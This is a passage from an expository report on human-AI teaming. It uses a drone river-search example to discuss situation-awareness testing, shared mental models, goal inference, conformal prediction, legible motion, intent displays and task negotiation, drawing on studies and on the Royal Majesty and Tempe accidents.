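When drone B comes back into contact, the operator doesn't know what water it has searched in the meantime, and she may have changed the plan. The drone can send the number of the plan it is flying, the stretches it has searched and the time it searched each one. This takes less time than exchanging full logs and makes the differences easier to find. If the operator has a newer plan, her tablet sends the changes and the drone reads them back.

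Repairing a misunderstanding sometimes means rechecking earlier statements. Wray and colleagues describe an agent and an operator who agree on an object as a reference point and later find that each had a different object in mind. Everything they have since said about that object is in doubt. If the operator and drone B meant different islands by "the island", they have to correct the name and also recheck each report that used it, including the report that the island was clear.

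### Stopping the exercise to ask

Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what an operator knows directly, by questioning her during a simulation. The experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blanks the screens, asks questions and scores the answers against the true state of the simulation. The questions cover perception, comprehension and projection, the three levels of situation awareness in Endsley's definition, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) also uses. For drone B, the experimenter might ask how much charge it has, whether that is enough to finish the stretch, and where it will be in two minutes.

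*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) adapts the technique to recorded drone missions. The researchers froze the video just after a drone had explained its behaviour. In some scenarios the explanation was false, such as a claim to have detected mist in clear air, and the researchers checked whether viewers noticed. A test of any mixed team should include false explanations, because otherwise an operator who just repeats the drone's account will score as well as one who knows what is going on.

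Freezing a task to question the operator has drawbacks. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* warns that researchers can measure only what they think to ask, and that a question can direct a person's attention. An operator who has twice been asked for the drone's battery charge will start watching it. Evaluators should therefore vary the questions and include some about things they don't expect to go wrong.

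A real search can't be paused to test the operator's awareness, either. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* reviews attempts to estimate awareness continuously from eye movements, brain activity and heart rate, combined with data from the system. It favours combining these signals over using any one alone. Eye movements in particular are hard to interpret, since an operator can look at the battery symbol without registering the number.

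The evaluator can assess the drone too, by reading its stored data at the moment of the freeze. But the drone may not use that data in its decisions. Researchers who study human teams mostly judge mental models by the expectations they produce, and the same approach works for the drone. If the drone's memory contains the new search boundary, the evaluator should also check that the planner's next route stays inside it.

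### Agreement and accuracy

Once both sides have answered, the evaluator can compare their answers. The shared-models review reports a field study of 71 military combat teams in which teams performed better when their members had more similar models, and also when their models were more accurate. These are correlations, and good teamwork may also produce similar models. The review also found experiments that were presented as studies of shared models but didn't measure them. One treated a shared display as equivalent to a shared model of the task, but a test should check whether the display produces one.

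Teammates' answers can be similar without being accurate. Suppose the evaluators freeze a trial of the river search and ask the operator and drone B the same 20 yes-or-no questions. The operator answers 15 correctly and the drone 16. They give the same answer to 15 questions, including 2 that both get wrong.

| | Drone right | Drone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator right** | 13 | 2 |
| **Operator wrong** | 3 | 2 |

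The 15 agreements are the 13 questions that both got right and the 2 that both got wrong. For example, both might record the stretch below the weir as empty, because the drone searched it before the canoeist drifted in, and both might place the boat crew at the wrong landing. A figure of "75 percent agreement" doesn't separate these shared errors from the correct answers. The five disagreements are easier to deal with, because comparing notes would reveal them and one side has the right answer in each case. If the two shared everything and always settled on the better answer, they could both be right on 18 questions, but someone would have to check the river again to correct the other two.

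Seventy-five percent is also less impressive than it sounds, because two agents with these scores would agree on 13 of 20 yes-or-no questions on average (0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.65) even if they had never communicated and their mistakes were unrelated.

A single accuracy score can mislead as well, because members of a team have different jobs. The psychologist Nancy Cooke therefore scores people's knowledge of their own role separately from their knowledge of their teammates' roles. She found that knowledge of teammates' roles often improves over time, and that this improvement is associated with better team performance. In the river search, an operator's mistake about the drone's battery charge probably matters more than one about its camera's shutter speed. The evaluators should decide which questions are critical before they see the answers.

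### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with about 1,500 people on board. Within about an hour, the cable to its satellite-navigation antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, calculating the ship's position from the last good fix, the compass heading and the speed, with no correction for wind or current. The only signs of the change were a brief alarm and small letters on the receiver's display. The autopilot kept steering by these positions. By the next evening the ship was about 17 miles off course, and it ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket. Nobody was hurt.

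The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation described several checks that seemed to confirm the false position. The autopilot compared the receiver's position with its own calculation, but the two matched because both came from the same compass and speed readings. The officers plotted the position on a chart every hour, but they took it from the same receiver. One officer saw a radar echo about where he expected a buoy and took it for that buoy, but it was a different one. The officer on the next watch never saw the following buoy but told the captain that he had. A second receiver, which used radio stations on land, was working all along, and comparing the two receivers' positions would have exposed the error.

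A freeze-and-query test that evening would have found excellent agreement between the officers and the autopilot. The evaluator would have found the mistake only by comparing the answers with a position from outside the system. The officers also needed to check a second source more than they needed to recheck the first. Similarly, an operator in the river search can't confirm that a stretch is clear by consulting the drone's own map.

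*Teamwork and Communication Methods and Metrics for Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Baker, Schaefer and Hill, 2019) cites a finding that poor communication accounted for about 40 percent of the situational factors in naval groundings. The false report of the buoy fits that pattern. But by then the officers had been giving each other the wrong position for more than a day, and sharing it more promptly would not have helped.

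### Measuring communication

Some researchers prefer to study what team members say to each other. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) argue in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* that interaction is more directly tied to a team's effectiveness than the knowledge its members hold. Their evidence comes from a simulation in which three people, communicating by text message, fly a drone to photograph targets. For each target, the navigator tells the pilot what is coming, the pilot and the photographer agree on the height and speed, and the photographer tells the other two whether the picture is good. Researchers can score whether these messages come in the right order and in time.

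In the main comparison, the pilot was software in ten teams, an ordinary participant in ten, and a trained researcher in ten. The teams with a software pilot matched those with an ordinary participant on overall score but handled each target less efficiently. The teams with a trained researcher did better than both other groups.

The messages help to explain the difference. Teams with the software pilot asked for information more often than they volunteered it, while the all-human teams did the reverse. *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019) treats volunteering information as a sign of anticipation, because it requires foreseeing what a teammate will need. The rhythm of the messages was also most regular in the teams with the software pilot and least regular in the ordinary human teams, with the best teams in between. A team that communicates the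 same way at every target may have trouble when a target is unusual.

The people contributed to that rigidity too. In an earlier experiment, the researchers told the navigator and the photographer that their pilot was software, although it was a person. These teams planned less than teams that knew their pilot was human, and their messages followed a more regular pattern. So an evaluator who finds rigid communication in a mixed team can't attribute all of it to the machine.

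Results can also depend on the choice of measure. The review *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* reports that teams with a software member score significantly lower on a measure of how they coordinate their awareness when something unexpected happens. Yet in the comparison of 30 teams, those with the software pilot overcame such obstacles about as well as the ordinary human teams, probably because one measure scores how the members informed each other and the other scores whether they got past the obstacle. A tester needs both, since a team may get past an easy obstacle despite poor coordination.

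Communication can be measured without stopping the work. Baker and colleagues describe methods ranging from sorting messages by hand to analysing voices, and offer a tool with which an observer records and maps who contacts whom. These methods don't show whether the messages are true. For example, the officer's report of a buoy he hadn't seen would count on such a map as timely information that he volunteered.

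### When an update makes the team worse

People learn where a machine tends to fail, and that knowledge can suddenly become false. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a game. Paid online workers sorted objects as defective or sound with help from an AI called Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or have the correct answer computed and earn nothing. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time, so a worker who always accepted its answer would break even. To do better, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, for example the blue squares.

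After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 percent. For some workers, the update only removed errors, so that Marvin failed only on small blue squares, and these teams improved. For others, the update also introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. These teams did worse than teams whose Marvin was not updated, because the workers had to relearn its weaknesses.

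Under the game's payments, a worker who knew exactly where the old Marvin failed would accept 80 answers over 100 objects and earn $3.20. A new version could get 85 right and still fail on 15 of those 80. If she kept accepting its answers on the same 80 objects, she would gain $2.60 on 65 of them and lose $2.40 on the other 15, leaving her with 20 cents. This is the worst case for an update of that size, and Bansal and colleagues do not report losses this large.

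They also let developers measure the problem with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the updated version also gets right. When they trained ordinary prediction models on 200 examples and then again on 5,000, the models improved, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score came from a model that predicted deaths in hospital. It was more accurate overall than its predecessor but failed on 60 percent of the cases its predecessor had got right.

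Their remedy is to add a penalty during training, with a weight set by the developer, for errors on cases that the old version got right. Up to a point, this made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy considerably. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by fitting the penalty to each user, and the benefit varied greatly between users.

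The game was simple and its workers had no expertise to draw on, which limits how far the result applies. An experienced doctor might notice a strange recommendation, but she might equally have stopped checking the kinds of patient for whom the system had always been right. A developer who updates the river drone's image software should therefore tell the operator which errors are new, as well as the overall accuracy. The update is also a reason to test the team again.

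### Work that goes on for months

The goal of a long project with AI agents may change while the files that describe it stay the same, whereas a search lasts hours and everyone in it knows what they are looking for. For *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) followed a scientific team, a machine-learning research team and their own group at Microsoft Research. The paper describes a cycle in which people build a shared basis for the work, act on it, diverge in their understanding and have to rebuild it.

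The scientific team had an agent ask its members structured questions, one at a time, before it wrote any code. One question drew different answers from three colleagues, who could then resolve the disagreement. But much of the discussion was never recorded in the files. Colleagues who were given the agent's code often got the result without the reasons for it.

People in the machine-learning team believed they were pursuing the same objective but had slightly different ideas of its priorities or of what would count as success. They often noticed the differences only at the next meeting, and members said that agents made this worse by producing more work than any one person could follow.

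Lindley's own group had stored its goals, specifications and the transcripts of 186 meetings in a place that both people and agents could consult. The agents looked first at the goals and specifications. But people changed their minds in meetings and while working on drafts, and often didn't update the goal files.

More storage alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. Lindley and colleagues cite research in which files of background information raised the cost of running coding agents but did not generally help them succeed. They also cite a finding that language models clarify and acknowledge less than people do, and seem to presume common ground. Such an agent may act on an outdated goal without asking whether it still holds.

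Lindley and colleagues recommend that the team rebuild its shared basis at "consequential moments", when someone is about to act on a record of uncertain status and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread, such as when handing work to someone else. They don't recommend constant checking, because asking and answering take effort and some differences of view are useful. The evidence is thin so far. The two outside teams supplied only four and seven participants, the third case is the researchers' own workplace, and nobody has yet tried the framework on a new project to see whether it prevents mistakes.

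Time stamps help the river team deal with old information because the operator can work out how far a person could have drifted since a stretch was searched. An agent can infer much less from the age of a goal, because a team may drop one goal after two days and keep another for a year. Time stamps are therefore not enough for goals. Someone has to mark a dropped goal as superseded, and the agent has to check for that mark before it acts.

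## Predicting behaviour and intent in both directions

A goal file or radio message describes what someone meant to do when they updated or sent it. During a search, people often change course before they tell anyone, so their teammates must infer the new goal from what they can see. A drone may have to predict which site a rescuer is heading for from her first few steps, while she predicts from the drone's turn whether it is coming her way.

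### Inferring a goal from two steps

Suppose a member of the boat crew has landed on the bank halfway between the weir and the island ford. Someone must search both on foot or from the air, and drone B should take whichever one she leaves. She hasn't said which she has chosen. The drone's software can treat her steps as evidence, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

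The last term, the prior, is the probability of each goal before she moved. The middle term, the likelihood, is the probability that she would take these steps if she had that goal. The software multiplies the two for each goal, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

To calculate the likelihood, the software needs a model of how people choose. A model in which she always takes the best step would rule out the ford after one step towards the weir, even if she was only walking round a puddle. The noisily rational choice model allows for such steps but makes worse ones rarer. The probability of an action grows with exp(β × value), where the value measures how well the action serves the goal. She moves at random when β is zero and almost always takes the best step when β is very large.

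Suppose a step in the wrong direction adds 2 units to her route, one for the step and one for walking back. At β = 1, a step towards the weir is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely if she is going to the weir as if she is going to the ford, and two such steps are about 55 times as likely. If the two sites started out equally probable, the probability that she is going to the weir after two steps is about 55/56, or 98 percent. At β = 0.25, each step multiplies the odds by only about 1.65, and the same two steps give 73 percent.

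The choice of β therefore matters. If people on this bank behave as β = 0.25 predicts but the software assumes β = 1, it will estimate a 2 percent chance of error in cases where it is wrong 27 percent of the time.

### When the model of the person is wrong

One remedy is for the robot to estimate β while it observes the person. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) treats β as a measure of how well the robot's model fits the person, rather than of how rational she is. Someone who walks round a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but a robot whose model leaves out the spill will predict her path badly.

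Suppose the crew member has radioed that she is going to the weir, and the drone considers β = 1 and β = 0.25 equally likely. She then steps away from the weir. The chance of that is 12 percent at β = 1 and 38 percent at β = 0.25, so the drone's belief in the lower value rises to 76 percent. After a second step away, it reaches 91 percent. Over the two steps, the drone's estimate of the chance that her next step will be towards the weir falls from 75 to 65 percent, so it should leave more room around her.

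Fisac's group used about ten values of β and gradually discounted older observations so that the robot's confidence could recover. They tested the method on 48 recorded walks by 16 people, replaying each recording while a simulated quadcopter flew through the same space. When people walked straight to a goal that the quadcopter knew about, the method did about as well as a fixed high or low β. When they walked round a spill that it didn't know about, the quadcopter generally kept further away from them and reached its own goal sooner than it did with a fixed β. When they walked to a goal missing from its list, it kept about the same distance as with a fixed β but finished several seconds faster.

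People in a recording can't react to a robot, so a recording can't test the method's assumption that they won't. Fisac and colleagues also approximate the risk of a whole flight by the risk at its most dangerous moment. They acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to correct it. The results show that a robot can quickly detect when its forecasts are failing, but they don't show how it would perform around people who step aside for it.

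Choosing the range of β values is a safety decision. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), the designer sets the lowest value according to how much unexpected movement the robot should guard against. Lowering β spreads out the forecast of where the person might walk, but it can't add a goal that the designer left out. If the crew member is going back to her boat and the software lists only the weir and the ford, it will divide all the probability between those two wrong goals. Her movements can't correct this, because under Bayes' rule a goal with a prior of zero stays at zero.

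### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour, so it was then more than 100 metres away and had ample room to stop.

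The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It could not tell from a single position which way she was moving, so it repeatedly treated her as stationary. When it kept a label long enough to use her recent movement, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or cyclist might. It recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of false alarms.

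The board also found that the designers had made no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. In terms of Bayes' rule, the software kept throwing away its evidence, and the true goal had no prior probability to begin with. Correcting one of these faults might not have been enough. With her full track but no such goal on its list, the software could still have forced her movement into the path of a cyclist. (The person supervising the car was looking at her phone, which is a failure of reliance rather than of prediction.)

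A test of the labels alone could have missed the danger, because "bicycle" was a fair description of a woman pushing one but led the system to predict the wrong path. Testers should therefore score the predicted path, including just after a label changes.

### Regions with a stated coverage

Knowing where people are unlikely to be may be enough for a drone to avoid them, even if it doesn't know their goals. Conformal prediction is a statistical technique for drawing a region around a forecast that should contain the true outcome a specified proportion of the time. Lindemann and Cleaveland (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, use it to plan paths around moving agents. The technique works with any forecasting software, however crude.

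Suppose the river team has 99 recordings of people walking along the bank that the forecasting software was not trained on. An engineer runs the software on each recording and notes the largest gap at any moment between the forecast position and the real one. She sorts the 99 gaps and takes the 90th smallest, say three metres. The drone then stays at least three metres from every forecast position.

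If a new walk is of the same kind as the recorded ones, its gap is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore a 90 percent chance that the gap is among the 90 smallest and the walker stays inside the moving circle the whole way. The method needs at least nine recordings to produce a finite circle at 90 percent.

Statisticians call the condition "of the same kind" exchangeability, which means that swapping the new walk with any recorded one would not change the probabilities. The method needs no theory of how people walk, and a poor forecaster only makes the circle bigger. This is an advantage over a model that depends on the right β.

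But 90 percent is an average over everyone. If four-fifths of the people on the bank walk and one-fifth run, a circle that contains every walker and only half the runners meets the target. A team that worries about runners should calibrate on them separately. Conditions can also change after the engineer makes the recordings. *When Environments Shift* (2026) deals with this problem for robots moving among other agents, whose behaviour may change with traffic, visibility or local social norms.

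### Motion that shows where the robot is going

People also need to predict the machine, and the way it moves can help or mislead them. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, distinguish two properties that engineers had often treated as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

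Moving predictably and making a goal obvious early can conflict when possible goals are close together. If a robot arm reaches straight for the right-hand of two cups, its path is efficient and predictable, but the first half of the movement looks much like a reach for the left-hand cup. An arm that swings out to the right takes a slightly longer path but makes its goal obvious sooner.

To plan such a path, the robot estimates which goal the person would infer from its movement. It assumes that she finds a goal less probable the more effort the movement so far would waste if the robot were heading there. For example, suppose the first part of the direct path wastes no effort if the arm is going to the right-hand cup, but would waste 0.2 units if it were going to the left-hand one. The odds are then e^0.2 to 1 in favour of the right-hand cup, a probability of only 55 percent. If the arm swings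 out instead, it might waste 0.1 units if it is going to the right-hand cup and 1.5 if it is going to the left-hand one. This raises the odds to e^1.4 to 1, or 80 percent. The planner searches for the path that gives the true goal the highest probability, with extra weight on the early part of the movement.

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 18 people who filled tea orders alongside a robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Each participant worked with three kinds of motion: legible, predictable, and functional, which avoids collisions but may take a twisting path to the cup. The main comparison came from the third order, where two possible cups stood close together.

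People coordinated better with predictable motion than with functional motion, and better still with legible motion. They also described the legible motion as more predictable, although it was less predictable by the researchers' definition. In a follow-up where they didn't have to infer the robot's goal, this effect disappeared. Some participants thought the functional motion was meant to deceive them.

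The comparison was unfavourable to functional motion because the researchers generated several functional paths and chose the least legible. The advantage of legible over predictable motion matters more to a designer, since both planners were designed to produce good motion. However, that result comes from a small study of one tabletop task in which the robot had very few possible goals.

In Dragan and Srinivasa's *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), novice users inferred a robot's goal better as its motion became more exaggerated, but past a certain point the motion confused them and their confidence fell. The paper therefore limits how far the planner may depart from the expected path.

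The river drones could use this with little extra flying. If a drone is flying 200 metres to one of two neighbouring gullies and bends its path 20 metres to the side at the midpoint, it flies only about four metres further. But the bend has to be clear from where the observer is standing, and a turn that is obvious from the bridge may be invisible to a boat crew directly below.

### Showing the machine's next moves

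An agent trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards through trial and error, may choose one action at a time and so have no plan to show. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) worked around this by training a second network to watch the agent and predict what it would do next.

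The study used a version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which two players share a cramped kitchen and earn points together by delivering soup. The players can't occupy the same square, so they block each other if both choose the same route. The second network took the last ten time steps as input and predicted the agent's next three actions, which the screen showed as a trail of arrows and icons. Three actions took 0.6 seconds in the game.

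The 87 participants each played ten 80-second games, two in each of five kitchens. One group saw no predictions, another saw random ones, and the third saw the trained network's predictions. After removing a few broken games, the researchers had 860 to analyse. Teams that saw the trained network's predictions scored significantly more than teams that saw none in four of the five kitchens. The layout of the fifth kitchen made the division of labour obvious, with one player filling the pots and the other serving, so the players rarely got in each other's way and had little need for predictions.

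Random predictions didn't help, so the gain did not come from the arrows themselves. People who saw random predictions also rated the cooperation as less efficient than people who saw real ones did. But nobody had told them that the predictions were random, and they still tended to give the predictor three or four points out of seven. A designer who relied on satisfaction ratings might keep a display that gives people no useful information. The experiment didn't test a predictor that is right nearly all the time but fails in an emergency, which is harder to recognise as unreliable than random arrows are.

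Most teams can show more than the next half-second. Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, organise the options along three dimensions:

- What the agent reveals: its present state, the reasons for its behaviour, or what it will do next.
- The level of the task, which also guides the timing: an immediate action, a short sequence of actions, or the overall goal.
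- The channel: sight, sound or touch.

In one example from Li's group, a robot drilling alongside a worker signals that it is ready for the next joint movement by vibrating a device on the worker's body. Only that worker feels the signal, and factory noise can't drown it out. In another example, a car shows the driver two routes to the airport, with the time and cost of each, before the trip begins. The group advises designers to present forecasts and reasons only during planning or quiet moments, and to keep signals short once the work is under way.

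For the river team, a drone about to pass behind a bend could show the operator where and when it will reappear. This forecast covers a short sequence of actions and belongs on the map, where she can check it again during the outage. A boat crew steering through fast water might need a sound instead.

The scheme is a helpful checklist, but Li and colleagues did not test it on users. They suggest that some signals carry over from warehouses to hospitals with little change, but a team that borrows a signal from another workplace should still test it again. They also suggest that unused combinations, such as touch signals about overall goals, may have potential, though that combination may instead be unused because a vibration can't express an overall goal very well.

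### When each side predicts the other

Each side of a team acts on its prediction of the other, which changes the behaviour the other is trying to predict. Suppose the drone and the crew member both follow the rule "search whichever site the other isn't heading for." If both set off for the weir, each sees the other going there and turns towards the ford, and then both turn back for the same reason. People who meet in a corridor can block each other in the same way. They can break the loop if one of them visibly commits to a side, or if they have agreed beforehand who gives way.

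The loop also undermines conformal prediction. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls the problem endogenous distribution shift. The robot changes its behaviour to allow for uncertainty about other agents, and they respond to the change. Recordings made before the change then no longer represent how they behave. If a car learns to leave pedestrians less room, for example, recordings of pedestrians near the more cautious car may be a poor guide to how they act around it now.

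Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulated a pedestrian who moves away from a car, paired with forecasting software that ignores this reaction. They aimed for 90 percent coverage, but it fell to near zero when they calculated the safety radius once and kept it. It also fell to near zero in the early rounds when they recalculated the radius after each new plan but did not allow for the pedestrian's response to the next one. A miss did not mean a collision, since the pedestrian was moving away from the car, but a region that almost always missed her could not support a safety claim.

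In the paper's own method, the car starts with a very large radius and collects data on how the pedestrian behaves. Before each change of plan, the software adds a margin to the measured radius. This margin equals the size of the change multiplied by a limit on how strongly the pedestrian can react to it. The method kept coverage at the target while the radius shrank to about 0.78. The fixed radii that failed were about 0.54, so the car had to stay farther from the pedestrian than it did with them.

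The method needs a lot of data and a strong assumption. The researchers ran each plan 1,000 times in simulation, which would be impossible for a rescue team. Someone must also know or estimate how strongly people can react. The proof that the radius settles requires the feedback between the plan and the reaction to be fairly weak, below one-third on the researchers' scale. In a second simulation, with six quadcopters, they set the feedback to 0.6, which the proof doesn't cover, and the radius still shrank from eight metres to about one. Simpler methods also prevented collisions in that simulation, because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid them in training.

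Mutual prediction can be built into how agents learn. An agent that trains only with copies of itself learns to predict those copies, which never take an unexpected route. In 2019, Carroll, Shah and colleagues studied this problem using the game Overcooked in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. As Wang and colleagues recount, agents trained by self-play can be very capable and still cooperate badly with people, and Carroll's group got better results by training agents with models that imitated human players. Later researchers used fictitious co-play, which trains agents with software partners of varying skill and needs no human data.

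Wang's group tested both kinds of agent with people, and the agents trained with varied partners scored significantly higher. But the network that predicted the agents' actions had a similar weakness, because it had learned only from games between software agents. The table gives the percentage of single actions it predicted correctly when the agents played first with software partners and then with people.

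| Kitchen | Self-play agent: software partner | Self-play agent: human partner | Agent trained with varied partners: software partner | Agent trained with varied partners: human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 79 | 82 | 90 | 87 |
| Double Rings | 71 | 62 | 88 | 78 |
| Double Counters | 74 | 66 | 85 | 77 |
| Matrix | 76 | 60 | 77 | 77 |
| Clear Division | 73 | 78 | 91 | 83 |

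Accuracy mostly fell when people were in the kitchen, by as much as 16 percentage points. The network was predicting the same agents, but people put them in situations that its training had not covered. Accuracy measured with software partners is therefore likely to overestimate accuracy in a mixed team. The display still helped in this game at these lower accuracies.

### What an agent's stated reasons add

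An agent built on a language model can describe its plan in words, but this doesn't necessarily remove the need for a separate predictor, because the description is only evidence of what the agent will do. Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how strong that evidence is. Suppose an agent checks its backups before changing a database in half of all sessions. It announces "I will check the backups first" in 95 percent of the sessions with a check and 60 percent of those without one. The announcement then raises the probability of a check only from 50 to 61 percent. If the agent made the announcement in only 5 percent of the sessions without a check, the probability would rise to 95 percent.

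A stated plan can still do things that observation alone can't. It gives people time to object before the agent first acts. It may also reveal a goal that an observer had not considered, and so correct a prior probability of zero. If the plan is specific, she can also check whether the agent follows it.

An agent may give a reason for its action, but this doesn't establish that the reason caused the action, or that the agent will act the same way when the situation changes. Even an accurate statement can soon be out of date, because the agent may revise its plan as it goes.

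An evaluator can adapt Wang's design to measure whether an agent's stated reasons help people predict its actions. One group would predict the agent's next actions from its behaviour alone, a second would also see its stated reasons, and a third would instead see plausible reasons from a different session. If the second group does no better than the third, the stated reasons aren't helping people predict. The evaluator should also count how often the agent does what it said it would, separately for routine and unusual cases, and start a new count after each update.

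### Measuring predictions

A prediction is useful only if it arrives in time to act on. Suppose drone B tries to predict which site each crew member will search, and it needs 30 seconds' notice to change course. An evaluator might find the following, with figures invented for illustration:

| Time before arrival | Destination predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 55 percent |
| 30 seconds | 70 percent |
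| 10 seconds | 93 percent |
| 5 seconds | 99 percent |

A supplier could truthfully advertise 99 percent accuracy, even though the drone would have to rely on predictions that are 70 percent accurate. The Tempe software also produced the correct prediction, but only 1.2 seconds before the collision.

The evaluator can measure the person's predictions in the same way. Dragan and Bauman's group recorded coordination time, the time from when the robot starts to move until the person correctly infers its goal. In the river search, the evaluator could freeze a simulation at set times before each turn and ask the operator where the drone is going.

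The second measure is calibration, which compares stated confidence with results. The evaluator collects every forecast the drone made with about 98 percent confidence and checks whether about 98 percent were right. If only 73 percent were, β is probably too high for these people. Good calibration isn't enough, because if people chose the weir and the ford equally often, software that always gave each 50 percent would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help predict which one a person would choose. For conformal regions, the evaluator should report size as well as coverage, since a circle as wide as the valley would always contain the walker.

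The third measure is the loss from being late or wrong. Suppose the drone loses one minute of flying time if it waits for the crew member to radio her choice, and six if it flies to the wrong site. If it is 98 percent sure she is going to the weir, leaving for the ford at once loses about 0.1 minutes on average, so it should go. At 73 percent, leaving would lose about 1.6 minutes on average, so it should wait. The break-even point is 83 percent. If β were set too high, the drone would leave when it should wait, and over many searches it would waste charge while reporting that it was almost certainly right. If a wrong prediction could bring the drone down on someone, rather than send it to the wrong site, the break-even point would be far higher, and the team would have to set it separately.

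## Negotiating goals and dividing tasks

A drone may correctly predict that a crew member is heading for the weir and still have a problem, because it was about to search the weir itself. One of them has to change plans, and the forecast gives no guidance on which. Most of a search runs without this kind of clash, since everyone follows the plan. Four events call for negotiation:

- The situation changes. For example, a walker reports a red canoe caught under a footbridge.
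- A goal becomes unreachable. A headwind drains drone A so fast that it can't finish its stretch.
- Two instructions conflict. The operator has told drone B to stay in radio contact and also to search behind the bend.
- One agent knows something that affects another's plan. The boat crew can see a cable across the river at the height where drone B is due to fly.

A planner that takes a fixed set of goals and returns a finished plan can't respond well to any of these, which is why goal negotiation is one of the ten challenges in making a machine a "team player".

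### What is open to negotiation

The river team can negotiate the order of the searches, the method, and who does what. It should not negotiate safety limits, such as the battery charge a drone reserves for landing, or who has the final say. A planner that could trade its landing reserve for search time would be most likely to do so when a life seemed to depend on it and the boat crew was directly below. If the team could negotiate who has the final say, it would have no way to end a disagreement. A responsible person can still change either rule between flights.

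It is not always obvious which constraints a team can negotiate. *Navigating Team Cognition* (Carraway, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes a scout team of one person, two ground robots and a drone that must deal with a suspicious package before a convoy arrives. The person must stay a safe distance from the package. The drone can watch for enemy fighters or look for a remote detonator, but not both. If the team finds several packages, its options include slowing or diverting the convoy. The deadline looked fixed but was negotiable with the right people, while the safe distance was not negotiable.

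An engineer should label each constraint in advance as fixed or negotiable, and have separate software reject any plan that breaks a fixed limit, whoever proposed it. Fixed rules can also conflict. If one rule gives the operator the final say and another requires a drone to keep a landing reserve, the specification must already state which takes priority when the operator orders the drone to use that reserve.

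### Propose, counter, confirm

In mixed-initiative planning, a person and a machine build a plan together, and either can take the lead when it has the better information. Suppose the operator hears about the red canoe. The exchange might go like this:

1. The operator proposes that drone B search the footbridge, and gives the reason.
2. The planner checks the proposal. Drone B would need most of its charge to get there and could search for only two minutes.
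3. The planner makes a counter-proposal. Drone A is closer and could search for six minutes, but this would leave the upper gorge unsearched.
4. The operator amends it. Drone A goes to the footbridge, and the boat crew walks the gorge.
5. The planner checks the amended plan, gives it a number and sends it to everyone affected. Each member reads it back before dropping the old plan.

The operator's reason in the first step lets the planner suggest another way to reach the same goal. If the operator had sent only "drone B to the footbridge", the planner could have accepted or refused, but it would have had no basis for offering drone A.

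The team also needs a rule for what to do while it negotiates. The drones can keep flying the old plan until a deadline, and if nobody has agreed by then, the operator's last valid instruction can stand. Meanwhile, each member gets further through the old plan, so a proposal that was sound when it was made may no longer be possible. James Allen and George Ferguson designed software for this job, called a collaboration management agent. It tracks each member's progress, looks for likely failures, checks proposed changes and reassigns the work.

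Carraway and colleagues propose a display to support such exchanges. It would show the goals, what each depends on, where events have departed from the plan, and how each departure changes the chance of success. When a goal is in trouble, the display would offer alternatives, giving the projected outcome of each before the details. It has not yet been tested. The group points out that people tend to take the first option that seems good enough. This is a reason for the design, but I think it is also a risk, because the operator may take whichever acceptable option the planner lists first. Testers should shuffle the order of the options and see whether the operator's choices change.

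### Dividing tasks among machines

Machines can divide tasks among themselves without involving a person in every exchange. The best-known method is the contract net protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980 and modelled on how firms put work out to tender. One machine acts as manager and announces a task, the abilities it requires, the information a bid must contain, and a deadline for bids. Machines that can do the task send bids. The manager awards the task to the best bidder, which does the work and reports back. The winner can split the task and announce the parts, becoming the manager for those parts.

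The protocol suits a team whose members know their own state best, since only drone B has an exact figure for its charge. But awarding tasks one at a time can give a poor result. Suppose two places need searching, each drone has enough charge for one, and these are the minutes of flying each search would take:

| | Island | Mill pond |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 4 | 5 |
| Drone B | 5 | 12 |

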